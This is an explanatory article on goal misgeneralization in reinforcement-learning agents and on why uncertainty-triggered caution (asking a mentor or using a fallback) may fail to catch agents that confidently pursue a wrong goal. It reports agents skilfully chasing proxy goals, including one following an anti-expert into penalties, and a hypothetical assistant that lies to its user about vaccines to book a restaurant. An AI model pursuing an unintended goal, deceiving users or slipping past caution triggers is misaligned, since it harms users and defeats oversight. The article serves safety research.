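# Uncertainty-triggered caution as a protection against misgeneralized goals

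## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Uncertainty-triggered caution is a safety method in which a learning system stops, asks a supervisor or switches to a harmless default whenever it is unsure. Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026) that AI systems will inevitably meet situations their training did not cover, and that they should detect those situations and then ask for help or take a safe fallback action. Goal misgeneralization is difficult for this method to handle because a system that has learned the wrong goal may pursue it skilfully when it ought to ask for help, and show no sign of uncertainty that a detector could pick up.

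### The coin and the right-hand wall

The usual example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well an agent handles levels it has never played. A character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Obstacles between them, some of them moving, kill the character on contact. Only the coin gives any reward. A level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so designers can train an agent on as many different levels as they choose.

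Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent so that actions leading to reward become more likely. In every training level, a coin worth 10 points lay against the wall at the right-hand end. According to Plaut, such an agent collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training. When the experimenters moved the coin to random reachable spots, the agent could still get through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

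The designers' intended goal here was to get the coin. The agent behaved as if its goal were to get to the right-hand end, a proxy goal that had earned the same reward in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by treating a goal as a reward function and sorting levels by whether they distinguish between two goals. In a non-distinguishing level, every way of playing that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, so training there gives no signal against the proxy. In a distinguishing level, at least one way of playing that is best for the proxy goal is not best for the intended goal. A level with the coin against the wall is non-distinguishing. Moving the coin usually makes the level distinguishing, but not always, because the agent will accidentally collect a coin that lies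 in its path. Langosco and colleagues computed how often an agent that ignored the coin would pick it up, and used that rate as their baseline.

Goal misgeneralization means that a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. In a capability failure, the system is incompetent in the new setting, as when the CoinRun character falls into a chasm or gets stuck. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot around the obstacles and scored worse than if it had stood still, because it kept collecting penalties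 even though it could observe them. Their definition also requires that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, in the sense that a little tuning would enable it to achieve that goal. "Goal" describes what the behaviour achieves, so the definition does not require a goal stored inside the system.

Calculation can also distinguish the two failures, at least in a toy world. Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a path through a small grid came from an agent pursuing one of a range of possible goals, rather than from an arbitrary policy with no goal. The probability was 0.9999 for a path to the target's former location, and about 0.07 for a policy that got stuck after its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers judge by watching how the agent behaves.

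The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the designers reward the wrong thing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates misspecification with an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right but did not improve the answers.

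### Policies and kinds of uncertainty

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action. It takes the form of an action distribution, which gives, for each situation *s* and action *a*, the probability π(*a* | *s*) that the agent does *a* in *s*. In the version of CoinRun released with *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), the agent sees each situation as a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and has 15 possible actions, so the action distribution is a list of 15 numbers that add up to one. Suppose that at the edge of a chasm the agent gives jumping right a probability of 0.98 and splits the other 0.02 evenly among the remaining 14 actions. A common summary of such a list is its entropy, −Σ π(*a* | *s*) ln π(*a* | *s*), which is 0.15 here. An agent with no preference would have an entropy of ln 15, or 2.71.

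Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, but not why. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the standard division. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance in the world, as with a coin flip, and more data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is due to missing knowledge. Someone who has no idea whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" is as unsure as someone calling a coin flip, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty.

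CoinRun has both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The game's physics are deterministic, but the choice of seed is random, so no amount of past play reveals whether the next level will open with a saw or a chasm. An agent that has met few wide chasms also lacks knowledge about whether a jump will clear one, and more levels would supply it. The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate cleanly because the division depends on what the agent observes. A single frame of a character in mid-jump does not show its velocity, however many such frames the agent has trained on, but adding the previous frame would resolve the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a classification problem in which adding one feature removes uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. Researchers also use the two terms in different ways, a complaint that motivates *Rethinking Aleatoric and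 Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024).

The textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty is the part of uncertainty that more training data removes. This definition fails for the question "coin or right-hand end?" *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves with a small construction that it can fail. Let *J* be a hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance. All training examples come from location 0, where the labels are fair coin flips whatever *J* is. At location 1 the label equals *J*. A learner predicting the label at location 1 has log 2 of uncertainty (one bit) after any number of training examples, but a single observation at location 1 reduces it to zero. Young calls this uncertainty mechanism-reducible because removing it requires changing where the data come from.

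CoinRun fits the pattern. Let *J* be the intended goal, location 0 the levels with the coin at the wall, and location 1 a level with the coin somewhere else. Another million ordinary levels would give no information about *J*, because the rewards would be the same whether the goal was to get the coin or to reach the wall. One scored level with the coin in the middle would show which goal is intended. The designers could also say which it is, which is why asking for help looks attractive.

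The last term is out-of-distribution, which describes a situation that differs from those the system was trained on. For an agent that has only seen the coin at the wall, a level with the coin in the middle is out-of-distribution, and so is a level with an unfamiliar background. How different a situation looks can be a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Moving the coin changes only a small part of the image but makes the two goals lead to different actions, while a new background changes most of the image without affecting which goal is right.

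### The proposal and its assumption

A cautious system of the kind Plaut describes needs a trigger and a cautious response. The trigger combines a measure of uncertainty that the system can compute as it runs with a threshold on that measure. When the trigger fires, the system may ask a mentor (a human or machine supervisor who can help) or use a fallback (an action or policy that the designers assume to be safe, such as doing nothing).

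Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built such systems for CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. One system uses the probability of the agent's most likely action as its measure. They recorded this probability on ordinary levels and used percentiles of the results as thresholds. With the threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asks the mentor for help whenever the probability is lower than it was on 80% of ordinary steps. The mentor, a second agent trained with the coin in random places, then picks the action. Some idealised rules of this type have also been proved to perform well, under strong assumptions about how far knowledge carries over between similar situations.

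The design protects against harm only if harmful errors come with high measured uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues state their version of this as a hypothesis: an agent in an unfamiliar situation would be unsure what is best to do, and its action distribution would therefore show high uncertainty. There are two steps in that, from unfamiliar to unsure and from unsure to a spread-out distribution, and either can fail. (In their runs the agent rarely asked on meeting the misplaced coin and mostly asked at the right-hand wall.)

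The assumption alone is too easy to satisfy. A measure that is always above the threshold never misses a harmful error, but an agent using it asks for help at every step and is useless. A good measure must also stay low when there is no harmful error to catch. Trinh and colleagues therefore report performance against the percentage of time steps on which the agent asks, and compare methods at equal rates of asking.

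### Uncertain about what?

An agent can be uncertain about which action serves the goal it has learned (for example, whether to jump now or one step later), whether its situation is familiar, or which goal its designers intended. The phrase "an uncertain agent" can mean any of these, but a trigger that tracks uncertainty about actions may not fire even when uncertainty about the intended goal is as high as it can be.

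In a level with the coin on a ledge overhead and flat ground to the right, the next action is obvious for an agent that has learned to go right. Its action distribution could easily look like the one at the chasm, with a probability of 0.98 on a single action and an entropy of 0.15 or lower.

Suppose there are two hypotheses about the goal, that the reward is for the coin or that it is for reaching the right-hand end. Bayes' rule weights the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the training record under that hypothesis. Both hypotheses predict every reward in training perfectly, so the weights are equal and training doesn't change the probabilities. If each probability starts at one half, the entropy over goals stays at ln 2, or about 0.69, throughout training, which is the maximum for two hypotheses.

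The exact figure depends on the initial probabilities and on the definition of epistemic uncertainty. Someone who initially assigned probabilities of 0.9 to the coin being the target and 0.1 to the wall would have an entropy of 0.33, and would also be unable to reduce it. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) considers two equally plausible models that make opposite predictions. Their epistemic uncertainty is maximal if it is defined by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if it is defined by how many models remain plausible, because only two are left. Disagreement seems the more relevant definition for an agent about to act on one of the two models.

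The same problem can arise outside the coin example. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. A lemma in the paper shows that if the goals diverge substantially outside those distributions, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, then it may return one that pursues the wrong goal. The lemma does not establish how likely this is. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee on clear worktops and then encounters one with a vase on it. The robot's training data do not determine whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral.

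An ordinary CoinRun agent does not represent uncertainty about goals. Its network outputs action probabilities and an estimate of future reward, not a list of candidate goals that a trigger could use. Someone would have to build in a hypothesis class, which is a set of possible goals the agent can consider. Even then, entropy over goals would be a poor trigger by itself, because it is just as high on ordinary levels, where both goals lead to the same actions and asking would waste the mentor's time.

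### Competent and confident

A system is competent if it behaves skilfully and confident if it has a low value on a stated measure of uncertainty, and neither implies the other. If two platforms lead equally well to the coin, a competent agent may split its probability evenly between them, with an entropy of 0.69, and still reach the coin whichever it chooses. Confident incompetence is also common. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that an image classifier mislabelled, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty and the other as a stone wall with 88%.

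The definitions of goal misgeneralization above cover skill and reward but not confidence. An agent that runs past the coin could in principle be uncertain at every step. Finding out whether such agents are uncertain requires measuring uncertainty itself, because misgeneralization can also produce cautious-looking behaviour. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression, each with two unknown values that the model had to get from the user. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?" before giving an answer. They describe the goal it had learned as querying the user at least once.

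## How a wrong goal is learned and pursued without visible doubt

The founding experiments on goal misgeneralization, from 2022, recorded where agents went and how much reward they collected. Langosco and colleagues used four settings adapted from simple video games. They trained a neural network that saw one image of the game at a time, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. The number of levels matters because an agent trained on only a few tends to memorize sequences of actions and play very badly in a new level, which would be a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization.

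### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

In CoinRun, the agent ran past the misplaced coin to the right-hand end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested how much variety would prevent this by training agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels made the agents miss the coin far less often, and more randomization helped further.

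An agent that has never seen the coin out of its usual place can still collect it often when it is moved. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested such an agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple rule that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava plausibly explains the gap, and they show the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

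The second setting is a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, then moved it, and the mouse went to the corner anyway. They also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a region around the corner. These agents did better as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these networks, which had been trained with a five-by-five region. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was close. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The network seems to have learned to pursue both targets, depending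 on the layout, so it is too simple to say that it learned the wrong goal.

In another maze, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line at a random location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the colour and the shape of its old target. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). The agent misgeneralized if the designers wanted it to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and the training did not distinguish between these goals.

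In the last setting, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, each of which took one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

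### Following a guide into penalties

Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent came from research on how agents learn from one another and was not built to fail. The agent must visit five spheres in an order that changes from game to game, and it observes the reward or penalty it has just received. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the correct order and could disappear partway through, so the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route, although it received no reward simply for following.

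In the test, a bot that Shah and colleagues call an "anti-expert" replaced the expert. It always went to a wrong sphere next, and the agent followed it despite the penalties. In principle, the agent could simply have noticed the penalty, left the bot and explored. But following the expert had been reliable in training, so the agent presumably had little occasion to learn that a penalty is a reason to stop following a guide.

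This is a problem for uncertainty-triggered caution. At every wrong sphere, the agent's input contained evidence that something was wrong, but its behaviour did not change. Such evidence can trigger caution only if it changes the quantity that the trigger measures.

### What the definitions count as competence

Langosco and colleagues define competence by the path an agent takes. They compare two explanations of a path τ. One is that it came from an agent, meaning a policy that pursues some reward function *R*. The other is that it came from a device, meaning an arbitrary policy *d* with no goal behind it. Each explanation averages over the possibilities, weighted by a prior η:

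p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η_dev(d)

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in testing and p_agt(τ) is higher than p_dev(τ) on average over its test paths. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each goal the agent might be pursuing.

They computed both quantities in a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were the accessible squares, all equally likely. An agent headed for its goal square but sometimes took a random step, and they averaged over all probabilities of a random step from 0 to 1. A device was a table that gave an action for each kind of cell it could face (empty, wall, start or goal). When a policy walked to the target's old location, the negative logarithms of the two probabilities were 14.1 for agents and 30 for devices, so the path was about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation. For a policy that wandered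 after its start had moved, the figures were 72 and 69, so the path was more probable under the device explanation.

Shah and colleagues provisionally define competence by what a system could do with a little help, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training. In goal misgeneralization, the system does well at an unintended goal in the test setting, even though such help would be enough for it to achieve the intended one.

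If an agent walks purposefully to the corner but its network cannot detect cheese anywhere else, Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure unless a little retraining fixed it. Neither group's definition considers the agent's confidence, because a path records the actions the agent took but not the probabilities it gave to the alternatives, and "does well at a task" describes only results.

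### Why the training record leaves the goal open

Shah and colleagues illustrate the cause with an example that doesn't involve a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and searches for weights that rank Alice's choices first. Her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. In the first record, she chose a nonstop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. The true weights score these flights at −10, −12 and −13. Weights of 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive night flights, score them at 9, 1 and 3, so they also rank her choice first, and they reproduce her second choice too. The assistant therefore cannot tell from the two records whether Alice prefers cheap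 or expensive flights, or whether she likes flying at night.

The assistant in the example takes the flight with the highest score. Suppose instead that it reported probabilities, computed in the usual way, with each flight's probability proportional to *e* raised to its score. The wrong weights would then give Alice's actual first choice a probability of 0.997, while the true weights would give it only 0.84. Offered a nonstop day flight costing 4 and a nonstop night flight costing 9, the assistant with the wrong weights would pick the night flight, which Alice would hate, with a probability of 0.999. (Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes these numbers without changing the ranking.) The 0.999 measures only how clearly the learned goal ranks the two flights, so it can't show whether that goal is Alice's.

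*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes the idea of an open record precise by defining a training environment that is ambiguous between two goals, here the training objective *U* and some other objective *U′*. The two diverge substantially if, under some distribution of situations, every policy that is best for *U′* does very badly on *U*.

The proof of the lemma on misgeneralization uses an agent that acts optimally for *U′* in every distribution. Because the same policies are optimal for both goals in training, this agent is also optimal for *U* there, so a method that may return any optimal agent may return this one. The agent then does very badly on *U* in the distribution where the goals diverge.

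The lemma proves that the training scores do not rule out the bad agent. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the training method may return any optimal agent. Real methods have biases, and the result would not apply to a method with a strong enough bias towards the intended goal. The formal setting treats an agent as a map from distributions to policies, so the agent in the proof adjusts flawlessly to every change in its surroundings, always in pursuit of *U′*. This matters for caution because it shows that an agent can respond perfectly well to novelty and still pursue the wrong goal.

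The paper applies the same reasoning to a system that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. If the engineer is right about every training example, "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" earn the same score. The two goals lead to different labels on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch.

An agent can also learn a proxy goal when some training levels distinguish it from the intended one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training in which a fraction α of the levels do so. If total reward per level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. Training only finds a policy within some tolerance ε of the best, so if α is no larger than ε, it can produce the proxy-pursuing agent. In their experiments,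 about 10% of levels had to distinguish the goals in two environments, and 1% in a third, before standard training reliably produced the intended behaviour. The 2% figure from CoinRun therefore can't be assumed safe in other environments.

Shah and colleagues saw the same thing in a game where apples earn reward, monsters cost it, and shields protect against monsters. They trained an agent on 25-step games, where monsters are almost always around and shields are worth having. Picking up a shield never earned reward, and the agent ate some apples, so the data contained enough information to tell the goals apart. In 200-step games, the agent still kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone.

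When several goals fit the reward, something else must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on features the network picks up more easily, or when it offers more frequent feedback, as when the agent can find keys more often than it can open chests. Predicting which goal an agent will learn is still a research problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts this for agents from over 100 training pipelines.

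### How training removes doubt without testing the goal

Suppose an agent at the edge of a chasm either jumps right, with probability *p*, or does something else, and only the jump leads to a reward of 1, so its expected reward is *p*. A typical network sets *p* through a score *z*, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each training step moves *z* in the direction that raises expected reward, by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is always positive. So *z* keeps rising, *p* approaches 1, and the entropy of the choice falls from 0.69 at even odds towards zero. The calculation is the same whether the reward was for the coin or for the wall, so each successful jump makes the agent surer of jumping without testing which of the two the jump was for.

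This sharpening is well documented in language models trained by reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a search agent's training run in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. *ENVS* (2026) cites an analysis by Cui and colleagues of PPO and three related algorithms, in which entropy did not rise at any step. The exception is training with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the action distribution spread out.

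Langosco and colleagues used an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, so their agents may not have become as sharp as the calculation without a bonus suggests. But the bonus does not preserve doubt about the goal. In the two-action example, a bonus of weight *k* stops the sharpening at *z* = Δ/*k*, where Δ is the difference in expected reward between the two actions. With *k* = 0.01, a difference of 0.05 gives *p* = 0.993 and a difference of 0.005 gives *p* = 0.62. These figures are only illustrative, because a real network shares its weights across many situations. They do suggest that the remaining entropy depends on how much the choice of action affected reward in training, not on whether the designers wanted the coin. It is high where the choice made little difference, as on flat ground with time to spare.

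A sharp distribution is also slow to correct. At even odds the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, but at *p* = 0.98 it is about 0.02, so a reward for the other action would move the score roughly a thirteenth as far per step. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar effect in a language model, whose behaviour changes little with further updates once its entropy is close to zero.

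When two goals earn the same reward, the learner's biases determine which one it learns, and further training raises the probability of actions that serve both. An ordinary agent keeps no list of candidate goals, so doubt about its goal could show only in its action distribution, and training gradually removes it there for reasons unrelated to the goal.

### Competent failure and confident failure need different evidence

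The causal account implies that agents should fail confidently, but the founding experiments did not measure the agents' confidence. Langosco and colleagues report where their agents went, how probable their paths were, and the future reward estimated by the critic, a part of the network that in CoinRun had learned a different goal from the part that chooses actions. None of these measures the policy's uncertainty. Shah and colleagues report rewards and object counts, and give response probabilities only for their language-model example. Mini and colleagues recorded action probabilities at the squares where paths divide, which is the right place to look for uncertainty, but they used them to show the effects of editing the network.

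An agent's success rate doesn't show how uncertain it is in any given maze. An agent that picks the gem in 89% of mazes might give the gem a probability of about 0.89 in every maze, or it might be certain in every maze, choosing the gem in most layouts and the line in the rest. A trigger based on entropy would behave very differently in the two cases. Maze layout is a strong predictor of whether the cheese-maze network reaches the cheese, which suggests that this network is closer to the second case, but the evidence is far from conclusive.

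Skill offers some indirect evidence of an agent's confidence. These agents sample their actions at random from the action distribution, so an agent that survives 95% of levels with ten deadly jumps must, at a typical jump, put about 99.5% of its probability on actions that clear the gap. The same reasoning doesn't apply when the agent walks beneath a coin on a ledge. A step to the left does no harm there, so the agent could spread its probability almost evenly over several actions and still reach the wall.

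Direct evidence that an agent is confident in a wrong goal comes from comparing its action distribution in ordinary play with its distribution when the intended and learned goals call for different actions. Trinh and colleagues did this in CoinRun, where their agent seldom asked for help when it met the misplaced coin. There is much less evidence that agents fail confidently than that they fail competently, which has been shown in several environments, by two research teams and with different training algorithms. Even for competent failure, the evidence shows only that it can happen. Shah and colleagues point out that many of their examples were built to produce the failure, and so reveal little about how common it is.

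### Why competent failure can be worse than random failure

With the anti-expert, the sphere-visiting agent scored far below zero, while random movement would usually have earned 0 or 1. Getting past obstacles to reach one sphere after another takes skill, and without that skill the agent would have received far fewer penalties.

In another of Shah and colleagues' games, damage builds up over time. An agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. Early in training, it acted almost at random and rarely felled anything, so there were usually ten trees. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose, but then it cleared the trees from most copies of the world and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered. The agent's own growing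 skill, rather than an outside event, created the unfamiliar situation of a world with hardly any trees.

Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one can only cause accidents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that better capabilities could therefore make outcomes worse if the goal stays wrong. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for its user, Alice. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, but the assistant is persuasive enough to talk her into going to a restaurant by falsely telling her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease.

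The harm done by pursuing a proxy goal depends on what lies along the way to it, so competence does not always make a failure worse. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin forfeits the reward but breaks nothing, and it still picks up more coins by accident than one that gets stuck at the first obstacle. With the anti-expert, the route brings a series of penalties, and even the crudest fallback, standing still, would have scored better than the agent's skilful play, provided that something had triggered the fallback.

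## How a rule of caution works and what its guarantees assume

A cautious system has to weigh the harm a wrong action might do against the burden of stopping to ask. Let *p* be the probability that the planned action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *h* the burden of asking a mentor, in the same units as *L*. Going ahead leads to a loss of *p* × *L* on average. Asking imposes the burden *h*, but a reliable mentor then prevents the loss. The system should therefore ask when *p* × *L* exceeds *h*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *h*/*L*.

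### The cost rule and the number it needs

The rule comes from pattern recognition. C. K. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the best way for a recognition system to trade errors against refusals to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong classification and a loss of *c* to a refusal, and says the classifier should refuse when the probability of the most likely class is 1 − *c* or less. Since *p* is one minus that probability, this means refusing when *p* is at least *c*, so *c* corresponds to *h*/*L*.

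Suppose a wrong action carries a loss of 10 and asking a question carries a loss of 1. The threshold for asking is then *p* = 0.1, where *p* is the probability that the action is wrong. In a CoinRun level where the coin and the right-hand wall call for different actions, an agent that gives each goal a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 5 whichever way it goes, so it asks. An ordinary CoinRun agent can estimate *p* only from its action distribution. If it gives running right a probability of 0.99 and takes *p* to be the remaining 0.01, it calculates an expected loss of 0.1 and runs right without asking.

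Given *p* = 0.01, going ahead is the correct decision. But the action distribution doesn't measure whether the learned goal is the intended one. If the true *p* is 0.5, the expected loss from going ahead is 4 higher than from asking.

Designers could try to compensate by exaggerating *L*, but this agent would not ask until *L* was above 100. It would then also ask whenever its most probable action had a probability below 0.99, even when two platforms led equally well to the coin and neither choice was wrong.

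The rule tolerates small errors in *p*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that when a refusal costs 0.2, a classifier makes the same decision at a probability of 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. Larger errors matter. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. Estimating *p* as 0.01 when it is really 0.5 is among the worst errors, because the estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold and the error repeats in every level of the same type.

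Later work distinguishes two reasons for refusing to classify an input, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls ambiguity and novelty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as refusing where the right label is unclear, and novelty rejection as refusing where there was little or no training data. A level with the coin in the middle calls for novelty rejection, because the agent has no data there and its action probabilities may not reflect that. The guarantees that Plaut and his colleagues have proved for cautious agents therefore use a measure of novelty, not the agent's action probabilities.

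### Heaven or Hell

The cost rule assumes *L* is known. An agent that doesn't know which actions are dangerous could try to learn this by taking them, and most learning algorithms with proven guarantees do roughly that. Plaut uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why this cannot be safe when errors are irreversible.

From the starting state, the agent can go left or right. One action leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it is 0 forever. Neither can be left once entered, and nothing at the start indicates which action is which, so the agent finds out only when it is too late to choose differently. Suppose the agent goes left with probability *a* and has *T* steps in all. Its expected loss compared with the best policy is *a*(*T* − 1) if Hell is on the left and (1 − *a*)(*T* − 1) if Hell is on the right. At least one of these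 losses is (*T* − 1)/2 or more, so no choice of *a* guarantees a good result.

The usual measure of such losses is regret, the reward a reference policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collects. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than *T*, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. In Heaven or Hell, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret by itself. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) credits Hutter's 2005 work with an earlier result about the same difficulty, that nobody can guarantee bounded regret across many environments with different traps.

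One way out is to use a weaker standard that judges an agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that once an agent has fallen into a trap, every policy counts as optimal by this standard, because none can do better from there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that aiming for this standard is also dangerous. An agent that is sure to become optimal in the long run can never give up on an action for good, because one more try might bring maximal reward forever. They prove that if the true environment offers no way to get maximal reward forever, then any event, including the agent's own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or stop being regularly accessible to the agent.

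The agent needs an alternative to trial and error. Many proofs avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent is reset after each attempt or that every state remains reachable from every other. Others give the agent a safety constraint or a safe policy in advance. A mentor solves Heaven or Hell more directly, because the agent can ask at the start and see which action the mentor takes without trying either action itself.

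### Guarantees for agents that can ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces *T* inputs in turn. For each input it either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its payoffs. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, so a low average risk isn't good enough. They define total regret as the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. Both total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks must go to zero as *T* grows. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in real life one can see whether a catastrophe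 happened but not how likely it was.

No algorithm can achieve this in general. The proof divides the numbers between 0 and 1 into short sections and, independently in each section, makes one of two actions safe and the other slightly risky. The mentor never causes a catastrophe, but its answer in one section gives no information about any other. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, and a risk that rises by at most 1 per unit of distance, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.0025%. But an agent that asks far fewer than 10,000 times has to guess in most sections, and if half its actions are wrong, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

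The positive result therefore applies only when the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies from that class and weights each by how well it has predicted the mentor. Each step works roughly as follows.

1. It chooses a candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and notes which action that candidate recommends.
2. With a small fixed probability it asks the mentor as a spot check, and lowers the weight of every candidate that predicted a different action.
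3. It searches its record of unfamiliar inputs for those where the mentor took the recommended action, and computes the distance from the current input to the nearest of them.
4. If that distance is above a threshold, it asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.

The proof needs both the spot checks, which limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test, which limits how bad each mistake can be. The spot checks occur whether or not the agent is in doubt, so they can expose a policy that is confidently wrong, but only on the steps that happen to be checked.

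Let *n* be the number of dimensions of the input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 1), and the number of questions grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the mentor's policy stays fixed.
- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, which means that a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes even if an adversary picks the inputs. Alternatively, it has finite VC dimension, a weaker condition on how many patterns of answers its policies can produce, and the inputs do not concentrate too heavily on any small set.
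- The agent can compute distances between inputs, and advice from one input carries over to nearby inputs. Plaut and his co-authors call this property local generalization.
- The mentor's own chance of avoiding catastrophe never falls below some positive minimum.

Since the guarantee is relative to the mentor's behavior, it offers little protection if the mentor is reckless. For high-stakes uses, the paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests avoiding the application if no such mentor is available.

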